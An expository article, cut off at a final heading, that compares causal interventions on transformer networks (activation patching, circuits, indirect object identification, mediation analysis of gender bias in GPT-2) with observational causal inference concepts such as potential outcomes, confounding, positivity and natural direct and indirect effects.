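# Causal Interventions on Neural Networks Compared with Observational Causal Inference

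## Activations, interventions and causal graphs

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher sets one of the network's internal values while it processes an input, lets the network recompute everything that comes after, and compares the new output with the old one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use these experiments to find which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour. They took their vocabulary from causal inference, which statisticians, epidemiologists and economists developed for subjects that are much harder to experiment on. Nobody can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a network on the same sentence any number of times, changing one internal value each time.

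Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the low-level variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, whereas those of weather, brains and economies are hard to access. They are right, but this precision settles fewer questions than one might expect. The reason depends on what the low-level variables are and what "manipulate" means in the theory of causation.

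### How a transformer processes text

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full equations in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and an outline of the computation follows.

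The network first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token in the text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for each token position and to which every later component adds something. The components come in layers, and each layer has two blocks. The first consists of several attention heads working side by side. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, multiplies the running vectors at those positions by a matrix learned in training, and forms their weighted sum. The network adds the result to the running vector at the given position, so heads carry information from one token's place to another's. The second block, the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), treats each position separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the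 resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Writing x for the running vector at one position when a layer begins:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Neither of these two lines overwrites anything, so Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. What one component adds stays available to all later components unless one of them cancels it.

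After the last layer, the network multiplies the running vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Heads take in nothing from later positions, so only the final position has access to the whole text, and the network uses that position alone to predict the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains this for a model with 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 numbers. GPT-2 small, which researchers have used for much of the work on interventions, has the same basic design but only 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by present standards.

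Since the running vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. However, the network normalises the running vector before each block and again before the unembedding, which involves dividing it by a measure of its spread. The terms add up exactly only if one holds that divisor fixed, and changing one head's output changes the divisor for every other term. An intervention on one component is therefore not perfectly local, even at the last step.

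### Structural causal models

The theory of causation that interpretability researchers rely on describes a system by equations. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use, a structural causal model has four parts: background variables U that come from outside the model, variables V inside it, a function for each inside variable that fixes its value from some of the other variables, and a probability distribution over U. Their simplest example has three equations, which one may write as

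Z = f(U1), X = g(Z, U2), Y = k(X, U3)

For example, Z could be how ill a patient is, X the dose the doctor gives, and Y the patient's recovery. In the causal graph, each variable has an incoming arrow from every variable that its function uses. Here the graph is Z → X → Y.

The operation do(X = x0) replaces the function g with the constant x0. The other two functions stay the same, so the model becomes Z = f(U1), X = x0, Y = k(X, U3). In the graph, the arrow from Z to X disappears. Most writers treat replacing the function and deleting the arrows as the same operation. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) works out the correspondence for deterministic models, including the awkward case of graphs with arrows that the functions never use.

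Doing is different from seeing, a point on which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) insists. If doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, then a large dose is evidence that the patient is very ill. If an experimenter gives everyone the large dose, it is evidence of nothing of the kind, because the dose no longer depends on the illness. (Should the illness also affect recovery directly, a comparison of high-dose with low-dose patients will mix the two influences, which is the problem of confounding.)

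Pearl and Bareinboim also distinguish between fully and partially specified models. In a fully specified model, the functions and the distribution over U are given, so one can compute the result of any intervention by running the altered equations. In a partially specified model, one typically has only the diagram and has to work out whether the available data determine the answer. People who study patients or labour markets nearly always work with partially specified models.

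### The network as a causal model

Anyone who has a network's weights is in the first. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a chain of three steps:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

The input X is the background variable, the activations H1 and H2 and the output Y are the inside variables, and the layers supply the functions. A given input and intervention determine every value in the chain. When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, it is usually because software draws tokens at random from the final probabilities after the network has computed them. To get a probability distribution over activations, one must specify which inputs the network receives and how often. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which sets out the same correspondence item by item, therefore defines the causal model as the network together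 with a distribution of inputs, and calls this framing standard in the field.

A made-up example shows how little is left to infer when the functions are known. Let f1(x) = x², f2(h) = max(0, 6 − h) and f3(h) = 2h + 1. On the input X = 2, the chain gives H1 = 4, H2 = 2 and Y = 5. Under do(H1 = 1), the constant 1 replaces f1 and the other functions stay the same, so H2 = 5 and Y = 11. The effect of the intervention on Y for this input is therefore 6. This value is computed exactly, so more data would not improve it. Under do(H2 = 0), Y = 1 and H1 stays at 4, because H2 does not affect H1. The input X = 1 would also have produced H1 = 1, so the first intervention is also a case of activation patching, in which the experimenter copies an activation from a run on another input.

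A transformer is the same thing with many more variables, which are the outputs of each head and each MLP at each position. Its graph is not much help because every component takes in the running vector, which contains the outputs of all the components before it. The graph therefore has nearly every arrow that the order of layers and positions permits. The functions don't help much by themselves either. Geiger and colleagues note that anyone with the weights already has every low-level causal fact about such a model, but that these facts don't explain why the model answers as it does. The aim of the experiments is to find a much smaller description that is still true of the network.

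### Single activations, directions and circuits

The usual way to study recorded activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the network's activations. But the network may not use the information that a probe can extract, as *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out. *Dead Salmons* demonstrates this with probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. It used the activations of BERT, an older language model, and trained separate probes on 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights. The probes on the trained model beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer could a statistical test distinguish their accuracy from that of the probes on the random copies. A random network has no mechanism for judging reviews, though its activations still carry traces of the words, which the probe picks up. An intervention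 instead tests whether changing an activation changes the output.

An intervention can set any activation, which is a number or vector that the network computes on the way to its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists activations of different sizes, including the running vector at some layer and position, the output of a single head or MLP, and a single neuron. Often none of these units represents just one thing, and researchers may then study a direction, which is a fixed combination of the numbers in an activation.

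Geiger and colleagues have a small example. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both are. Between input and output sit two neurons, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

Y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2, Y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The last step undoes the rotation, so the network works perfectly, though neither neuron stands for either input. Suppose both inputs are 1, and an experimenter wants the network to proceed as if x1 were 0. Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (0, 1) will not do it. The neurons then hold 0.34 and 0.60, which un-rotate to about 0.12 for x1 and 0.68 for x2, a pair that no input produces. What does work is to change the activation only along the direction (0.94, −0.34), on which the network stores x1. In general, to make an activation vector a take the value c along a direction v of length one, one replaces it with

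a + (c − v·a)v

which leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Several directions together span a subspace, and the same recipe applies: keep the part of a outside the subspace and replace the part inside. In the rotated coordinates this is an ordinary do-operation.

This treatment especially suits the residual stream, because its individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. MLP neurons are different, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. Attention heads fall somewhere in between. They look like natural units, but *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that, in transformers trained to track several independent quantities, the computations for different quantities can share heads even though the quantities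 occupy orthogonal subspaces.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out some task. Writers disagree about how much of the task it must perform. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define it in *Interpretability in the Wild* as the part of the computational graph responsible for a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires the subset to fully recreate the network's input-output behaviour on its own. The best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, consists of 26 heads and achieves 87% of the full network's score on its task, so it meets the first definition but not a strict reading of the second. Under either definition, a circuit has a defined output only once someone has chosen what the rest of the network contributes.

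### Indirect object identification

The task for that circuit is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The task can be solved by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

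They scored the network mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5 (invented but realistic figures), a difference of 3.5. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". If an intervention changes the logits to 14.0 and 13.0, the difference falls to 1.0 and the ratio to less than 3. The measure also fits the structure of the network because, apart from the normalisation, it is the dot product of the final running vector with a single direction, the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Each component therefore adds its own positive or negative share.

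Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability for the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. It probably counted a prompt as correct only when the right name was more likely than every other token, rather than just the other name.

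Changing the prompt alone can reveal something about how a network works. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the mean logit difference dropped to 1.23 and the network gave the wrong name a higher logit on 23% of prompts. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. The network evidently relies on detecting which name occurs twice, but the experiment does not show where in the network this happens. To find out, they had to intervene on activations. When they disabled all three of the heads they had identified as copying the right name to the output, the logit difference surprisingly fell by just 5%, because other heads that do not normally move the name to the output did so instead.

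The measurement was exact for GPT-2 small with three heads disabled, but it was a poor guide to what those heads do when left alone. The three-step chain gives a simpler example of the same problem. Under do(H1 = −1), H2 is exactly 7 and Y is exactly 15. But H1 is a square, so no input makes it negative, and no input takes Y above 13. If an experimenter can set any activation to any value, what can we learn from the response about the network when nobody intervenes?

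## What must be inferred from data and what a network lets one compute

People who study patients or labour markets spend most of their effort finding out what the response to an intervention would be, so they seldom ask what that response reveals. Causal inference is largely a theory of how to estimate the response from other people's outcomes, and what assumptions this requires. Most of those assumptions are unnecessary when studying a neural network.

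### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on a patient as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. They call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a section of van Buuren's textbook on missing data, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one with a new surgery. The effect of the surgery on Joyce is 1 − 4 = −3 years. If she gets the standard treatment, however, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery, so they are missing one of the two outcomes they need to calculate the effect.

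Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, or therefore the treatment's effect on that unit. (A unit is whatever the treatment acts on, such as a patient, a plot of land or a room.) Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Holland emphasized "observe" because people often know a good deal about the outcome they did not see. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would lose that confidence if the light had been flickering on its own beforehand.

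The confidence depends on the assumption that the unit stays the same between two measurements. Holland splits this assumption into two parts. Temporal stability means that the outcome without treatment does not depend on when it is measured. Causal transience means that going through the untreated condition and being measured does not affect the later outcome. If both hold, an experimenter can measure the unit first without the treatment and then with it, and take the difference as the effect. Careful work can make the assumptions plausible for a piece of laboratory equipment, though in Holland's view never certain. They fail for a year-long arithmetic course, since a child who has taken one course cannot go back and spend the same year on another.

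For a network, both assumptions follow from the way the computation works. Training has ended, the weights are fixed, and a run does not alter them. An ordinary run and a run with one activation changed therefore give both potential outcomes for the same unit, which is the input, and their difference is the exact effect for that input. (In practice the software must not carry stored values over from one run to the next, and rounding on parallel hardware can change the last digits. Repeating the unaltered run will expose either problem.)

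Neuroscience is an intermediate case. Lesion studies compare people with and without damage to a brain region. Nobody randomised the damage, which after a stroke rarely matches the borders of a region, and the rest of the brain may have had months to reorganise. Stimulation is closer to the network experiment because the experimenter can switch a current or magnetic pulse on and off many times in the same person. But the comparison still assumes that the person's responses are stable over time and that the effects of each stimulation are transient, and fatigue, learning and after-effects can undermine these assumptions. The current also reaches many cells at once, when the experimenter would often prefer to set a single one.

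### What observational studies assume instead

Where nobody can measure a unit twice, statisticians give up on the individual effect and aim for the average one, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. This helps because the two means can come from different people. The trouble is that the people who took the treatment may not be typical. If the treatment has the same effect T on everybody, Holland shows that the observed difference between treated and untreated people equals

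T + {E[Y(0) among the treated] − E[Y(0) among the untreated]}

The term in braces is the confounding, which arises, for example, when doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients. If the drug adds two years to everyone's life, but the treated patients would have lived three years without it and the untreated patients live six, the drug appears to shorten life by a year, because 2 + (3 − 6) = −1.

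*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* lists three assumptions that let researchers infer a causal effect from observational data: exchangeability, consistency and positivity. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) discusses the same three as identifiability conditions.

Exchangeability is the assumption that treated and untreated people would have had the same outcomes on average if all of them had received the same treatment. It is usually false for the population as a whole, so researchers assume it only among people who are alike in everything measured, such as patients of the same age and severity of illness. This amounts to assuming that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that researchers cannot fully test such assumptions statistically and have to defend them with theory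 or existing evidence about the process. A critic can always propose another unmeasured factor, which the data alone can rarely rule out.

An intervention on a network does not need this assumption, because the comparison run uses the same input and has the same values everywhere upstream of the intervention. A researcher who only correlates recorded activations with outputs still has to account for confounding, because the input is a common cause of nearly everything in the network.

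Consistency requires the treatment to be defined precisely enough that it does not have several versions with different effects. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, which follows patients with end-stage kidney disease, describes a case where consistency fails. A patient can change the index by eating more protein, exercising or having an inflammation treated, and each may affect survival differently. Even with perfect data, therefore, raising the index has no single effect to estimate.

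There is only one way to set a given neuron in a network to 0 at a given position. But researchers often care about something less precisely defined, such as "the effect of this head", which leaves open what should replace the head's output. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Here the alternative could be zero, an average or a value from another input, and these can give different results. Researchers can compute the effect relative to any of them, but they still have to decide which one to use.

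Positivity requires that every treatment occurs among every kind of person. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes gaps that arise by chance, because a possible combination is rare or absent in the data, from gaps that arise by necessity. For example, people born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy, so its effect is undefined for them. A statistician can either extrapolate to the affected groups or drop them, in which case the estimate describes only the people who remain. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out that violations prevent valid inference even when there is no confounding, so positivity is a separate requirement from exchangeability. Positivity is also easier to check, because an empty group is visible in the data. In a network, the experimenter can apply any treatment to any input, including treatments that the input would never have received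 without intervention.

### What a randomised trial leaves open

In a randomised trial, something like a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. The toss is unrelated to how ill anyone is and to Y(0) and Y(1), so the term in braces is zero apart from chance imbalances, which shrink as the trial grows. Randomisation also ensures positivity among the participants, since each of them could have been assigned to either group. It works even when nobody knows what the confounding factors are, which is why medicine relies so heavily on trials.

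The result is still only an average. A drug that adds a year to every patient's life has the same average effect as one that adds five years for half of the patients and takes three from the rest. The spread of outcomes in the two groups might suggest that the effect varies, but it does not identify the patients whom the second drug harms, because no patient was observed under both conditions. Holland suggests estimating the effect separately in subgroups. If the estimates differ, the effect is not constant, but if they agree, it may still vary within each subgroup. Holland writes that an average over very different effects can be irrelevant to someone interested in a particular patient, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

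With a network, researchers work in the opposite order, computing the individual effects first and then averaging them. If they look at the individual effects, they can see when a head helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half, which the mean alone would not show.

Statistics returns when researchers want to say something about inputs they have not run. Asiaee therefore defines a reported score as a mean over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and asks how far the mean of a finite sample may lie from it. For scores between 0 and 1 and n independent tests, the sample mean lies within

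√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.05 with 95% confidence, one needs 738 tests by this formula, and to get within 0.01 about 18,400. That is a lot of patients but an easy number of runs for a small model. The formula assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. Someone who watches the results come in and stops when they look good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also supplies. None of this uncertainty concerns what the network does on an input that the researcher has already run.

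### Two weights that natural runs cannot separate

A very small network shows what interventions add to observation. The input x is 0 or 1, and

A = x, B = x, y = 2A + B

An observer who only watches this network sees two kinds of run. When x = 0, all the activations and the output are 0. When x = 1, A and B are both 1 and y is 3. Suppose the observer knows that y is a weighted sum of A and B and wants to find the weights. The true weights, 2 and 1, fit the data, but so does any other pair that sums to 3, such as 3 and 0 or 10 and −7, because every such pair gives y = 3x. More runs would not help identify the weights, because each would repeat one of the two already seen.

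Both earlier difficulties arise here. The input is a common cause of A and B, so neither varies independently of the other. Positivity also fails, because no run with B = 1 has A = 0. Randomising x, as a trial would, only confirms that changing x from 0 to 1 raises y by 3. It does not show how much of that effect goes through A and how much through B.

Two further runs determine the effects of A and B. With x = 1, the experimenter first sets A to 0. B stays at 1 because it depends on x and not on A, so y is 1. The ordinary output is 3, so the effect of A is 2. The experimenter then restores A and sets B to 0, which gives y = 2, so the effect of B is 1. An observer who had chosen the weights 10 and −7 would have predicted −7 for the first run.

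In this example, we could also have read the weights from the equation. In a real network, no single weight gives an activation's effect on the output, so the practical way to find that effect is to run the altered network.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Researchers often want to know how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The manufacturer is considering changing the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know whether it would still work. To find out, one has to compare patients with and without the drug while each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

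Write M(0) and M(1) for a patient's aspirin intake without and with the drug, and Y(a, m) for the outcome when the experimenter sets the drug to a and the aspirin to m. Pearl's definitions are then

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The direct effect is the change in outcome when the patient gets the drug but aspirin stays at its untreated level. The indirect effect is the change when the patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. These effects are called "natural" because each patient's own behaviour sets the level of the mediator. Giving everyone the same aspirin dose m and comparing Y(1, m) with Y(0, m) yields what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, which can be quite different.

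Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, but the controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though the patient recovers with the drug and not without it. The two natural effects therefore need not add up to the total effect. Pearl proves that they do in linear systems, where reversing a change in treatment always only flips the sign of its effect.

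Pearl shows that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated with the mediator held at its treated level. For this patient that is 0 − (−1) = 1. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, define the indirect effect as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). Under this definition, the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect, and this patient's whole recovery is attributed to the aspirin. When treatment and mediator interact, the share of the effect that goes through the mediator is therefore partly a matter of convention, even with exact measurement.

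Both conventions require Y(1, M(0)), the outcome when the patient takes the drug but aspirin is at its level without the drug. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in random order, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial records the outcomes with and without the drug, each at the aspirin level that occurs under that treatment, so it does not record Y(1, M(0)). To observe Y(1, M(0)), one would have to note the patient's aspirin intake without the drug, return the patient to the original state, and then give the drug while holding aspirin at the noted level.

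Could one assemble the answer from two ordinary experiments? In one, researchers randomise both drug and aspirin and learn the average of Y(1, m) for each dose m. In the other, they randomise only the drug and learn how M(0) is distributed. Weighting the averages by that distribution gives

Σ over m of E[Y(1, m)] · P(M(0) = m)

This equals E[Y(1, M(0))] if people who would take dose m without the drug respond to the drug plus dose m in the same way as everyone else. Researchers usually guarantee this by assuming that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0). They call this cross-world independence because it relates the dose a person would take in a world without the drug to how the same person would fare in a world with it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that experiments cannot in general identify natural effects without an untestable assumption of this kind.

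Andrews and Didelez construct a case where the cross-world independence assumption fails even though there is no confounding within either treatment group. Suppose surgeons replace worn knees, and the question is how much of the improvement in quality of life comes from faster walking. Some people carry a genetic variant that slows their walking by damaging the natural knee joint and, separately, makes surgical wounds scar badly. The variant doesn't affect walking after surgery, because the joint is artificial, and it causes no scars without surgery, because there is no wound. It therefore doesn't confound walking speed with quality of life in either group. But it links the walking speed a person would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with it, and no one ever observes both in the same person.

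Without assuming cross-world independence, one can still compute a range for the natural direct effect. Andrews and Didelez give formulas for the case where drug, mediator and outcome are all yes-or-no variables. Suppose half of patients take aspirin when off the drug, the recovery rate on the drug is 50% both with and without aspirin, and 30% recover without the drug. Under cross-world independence, the natural direct effect is 0.5 − 0.3, or 20 percentage points. Without the assumption, it can lie anywhere from −30 to +70 points. Enrolling more patients would not narrow this range, since it comes from not knowing which patients would respond to which combination of drug and aspirin. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives such ranges by linear programming.

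In a network, by contrast, the researcher has recorded M(0) and can hold the mediator at that value with one extra run. Let x be the treatment in the small network above and A the mediator. The ordinary runs give y = 0 for x = 0 and y = 3 for x = 1. With x = 1 and A held at 0, its value in the x = 0 run, y is 1, so the natural direct effect is 1. With x = 0 and A set to 1, y is 2, so the natural indirect effect is 2. Because the network is linear, the two effects add up to the total effect of 3.

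Naimi (2014) lists the reliance on outcomes from incompatible worlds as one reason the interpretation of natural effects is controversial in epidemiology. That objection does not apply to networks, because the mixed outcome is the output of a run.

### How mediation analysis came to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They remarked that Holland's problem does not arise for a trained model, because they could produce its outputs "under any conceivable interventions on the units". The units were sentences, the treatment was a change to the text, and the mediators were neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 models.

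They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it had when the word was "man". This is activation patching, though they did not call it that. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

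The neuron analysis covered 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. The average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. A trial on people would have needed a separate comparison for each group to find this difference, whereas here the effect had already been computed for each sentence.

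One study of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" when "she" was changed to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as large an indirect effect as intervening on all of them, and most of the first heads selected were in the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the total for all heads includes some cancellation.

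The direct and indirect effects of the heads roughly added up to the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a non-linear network. Vig and colleagues showed that for the effects to add up, changing the mediator must make the same difference to the ratio whether or not the text has changed. This held approximately for GPT-2 on their sentences, but it may not hold for other models or prompts.

The indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 small, however, summed to 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues took this as a sign that neurons work in synergy, but the way they measured effects probably accounts for some of the gap. If each of two neurons triples the ratio, their formula gives each an effect of 2. Together the neurons multiply the ratio by nine, which gives an effect of 8, twice the sum. Vig and colleagues report that their results held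 up under other measures of bias. Either way, the exact effects of individual neurons were a poor guide to their joint effect.

In these experiments, replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender that the word suggests but also removes the profession. The measured effect is exactly that of replacing the word, and attributing it to gender requires a further inference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for claims about setting an activation to a stated number, which one can check by rerunning the model, but more reasonable for claims about concepts.

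### Positivity when every run has an output

When no patients of a certain kind received a treatment, an epidemiologist has no outcomes to average, and any estimate for that group comes from a model fitted to other people. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* calls this "guessing" and gives the example of a prediction model developed on adults and applied to teenagers. The guess may be good if the relation with age continues smoothly below 18. If the model uses tumour location as a variable and the hospital that supplied the data doesn't treat tumours in a certain location, there may be no way to make a prediction for patients who have them.

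A network has no such gaps, because its functions accept any numbers. In the example with y = 2A + B, no input produces A = 0 together with B = 1, but the run with that combination still returned 1, just as the ordinary run returned 3. Only combinations that no input produces could have separated the two weights, since the natural runs are compatible with every pair of weights that sums to 3.

An epidemiologist who goes beyond the data may wrongly estimate how the teenagers would respond. A researcher who intervenes on a network avoids this risk, because the network's output under the intervention is the real response. But that response may be unrelated to what happens in ordinary runs. In the example it is related, because the network uses the same two weights in every run. Training a language model, however, adjusts the weights according to the outputs on training texts, and doesn't directly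 constrain what later layers do with a combination of activations that no text produces.

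## Activation patching and the choice of the second input

A network accepts any number as an activation, so the experimenter has to choose one. Activation patching uses the value from the network's run on a second input. The network has therefore produced each patched value, though usually not together with the values around it. A patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of second input determines much of what the experiment can find.

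### Three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which has three runs. In the clean run, the experimenter stores the network's activations on a prompt it answers correctly. In the corrupted run, the network gets an altered prompt with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation, such as the output of one attention head, set to its stored value from the clean run.

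For the IOI task, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose correct answer is "John". Let LD be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in all three runs. The normalised effect of the patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.3 in the corrupted run and −1.6 in the patched run (invented figures). The effect is 1.7/6.8 = 0.25. "John" is still more likely than "Mary", but the patch has moved LD a quarter of the way from its corrupted value to its clean value. An effect above 1 means that the patched run favours "Mary" more than the clean run did. A negative effect means that the clean activation made "Mary" less likely, as happens with heads that suppress the right answer.

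An intermediate effect is harder to interpret. If a patch destroys the network's ability to tell the names apart, LD will be 0 and the effect will be 3.3/6.8, or 0.49, even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and advise looking at the two logits separately. The ratio also becomes unstable when the altered prompt barely changes the answer, because the denominator is close to zero. To limit this problem, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) caps the most extreme results, and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps only facts with large enough margins.

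### Restoring and inserting

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted run. They call restoring clean values "denoising" and inserting corrupted ones "noising", even when the experiment involves no random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it.

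The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and the output depends on them in one of three ways:

| Output | Restore A in the corrupted run | Insert corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| A OR B | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
| (A + B)/2 | rises from 0 to 0.5 | falls from 1 to 0.5 |

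If the output needs both components, restoring them one at a time finds neither. This is the AND row of the table, and it matches the patient who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin. Inserting corrupted values one at a time misses both components when either is enough, as happens when a network has backup components. In mediation analysis, restoring corresponds to Pearl's definition of an indirect effect, and inserting corresponds to that of Andrews and Didelez.

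"Sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output alone does nothing because the word "Peace" is still missing. The head still matters, since the neuron's clean value already contains the head's contribution, and inserting a corrupted value for the head into the clean run would break the behaviour.

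Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most automated searches for circuits only insert corrupted values. They searched GPT-2 small both by inserting corrupted values and by restoring clean ones. They classified connections found only by inserting as AND connections, and those found only by restoring as OR connections. To test the classification, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little damage. Circuits found using both methods reproduced the network's output about as well as those found by inserting alone. But removing these circuits from the network hurt performance on the task more, so they probably left out fewer of the parts that matter.

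Copying an activation from prompt 1 into a run on prompt 2 is the same experiment whichever prompt is called clean, so restoring alone covers both directions if each prompt in a pair is used once as the clean one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) swaps the roles this way for 160 prompt pairs and analyses the two sets of runs separately, since the network may not represent short-term and long-term preferences symmetrically.

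### Full and partial patches

Suppose the experimenter copies the running vectors at every position after layer 6 from the clean run. The later layers receive no other input, so they compute exactly what they computed in the clean run, and the effect is 1. The same is true after any other layer. A full patch therefore never puts the later layers in an unnatural state, but it can't be used to find where in the network the relevant computation happens.

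Patching a single position is sometimes enough to restore the output. If two prompts differ only in a one-token word, copying that word's embedding turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, copying the vector at the final position restores the output, because the network predicts from that vector alone. Since large effects at these two places are guaranteed, only the effects in between are informative.

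To locate anything, then, one has to copy only some of the activations that matter. In the earlier network with y = 2A + B, restoring only A in the run with x = 0 has a normalised effect of 2/3, but it puts the network in the state A = 1, B = 0, which neither input produces. Patching one head in a transformer likewise combines that head's response to one prompt with the other components' responses to another.

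In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that an advantage of patching is that components only take values "that they would *actually realize*". This is true of each patched component separately, but even with a natural second input, the patched run may combine values that would never occur together on a natural input.

### What the second input selects

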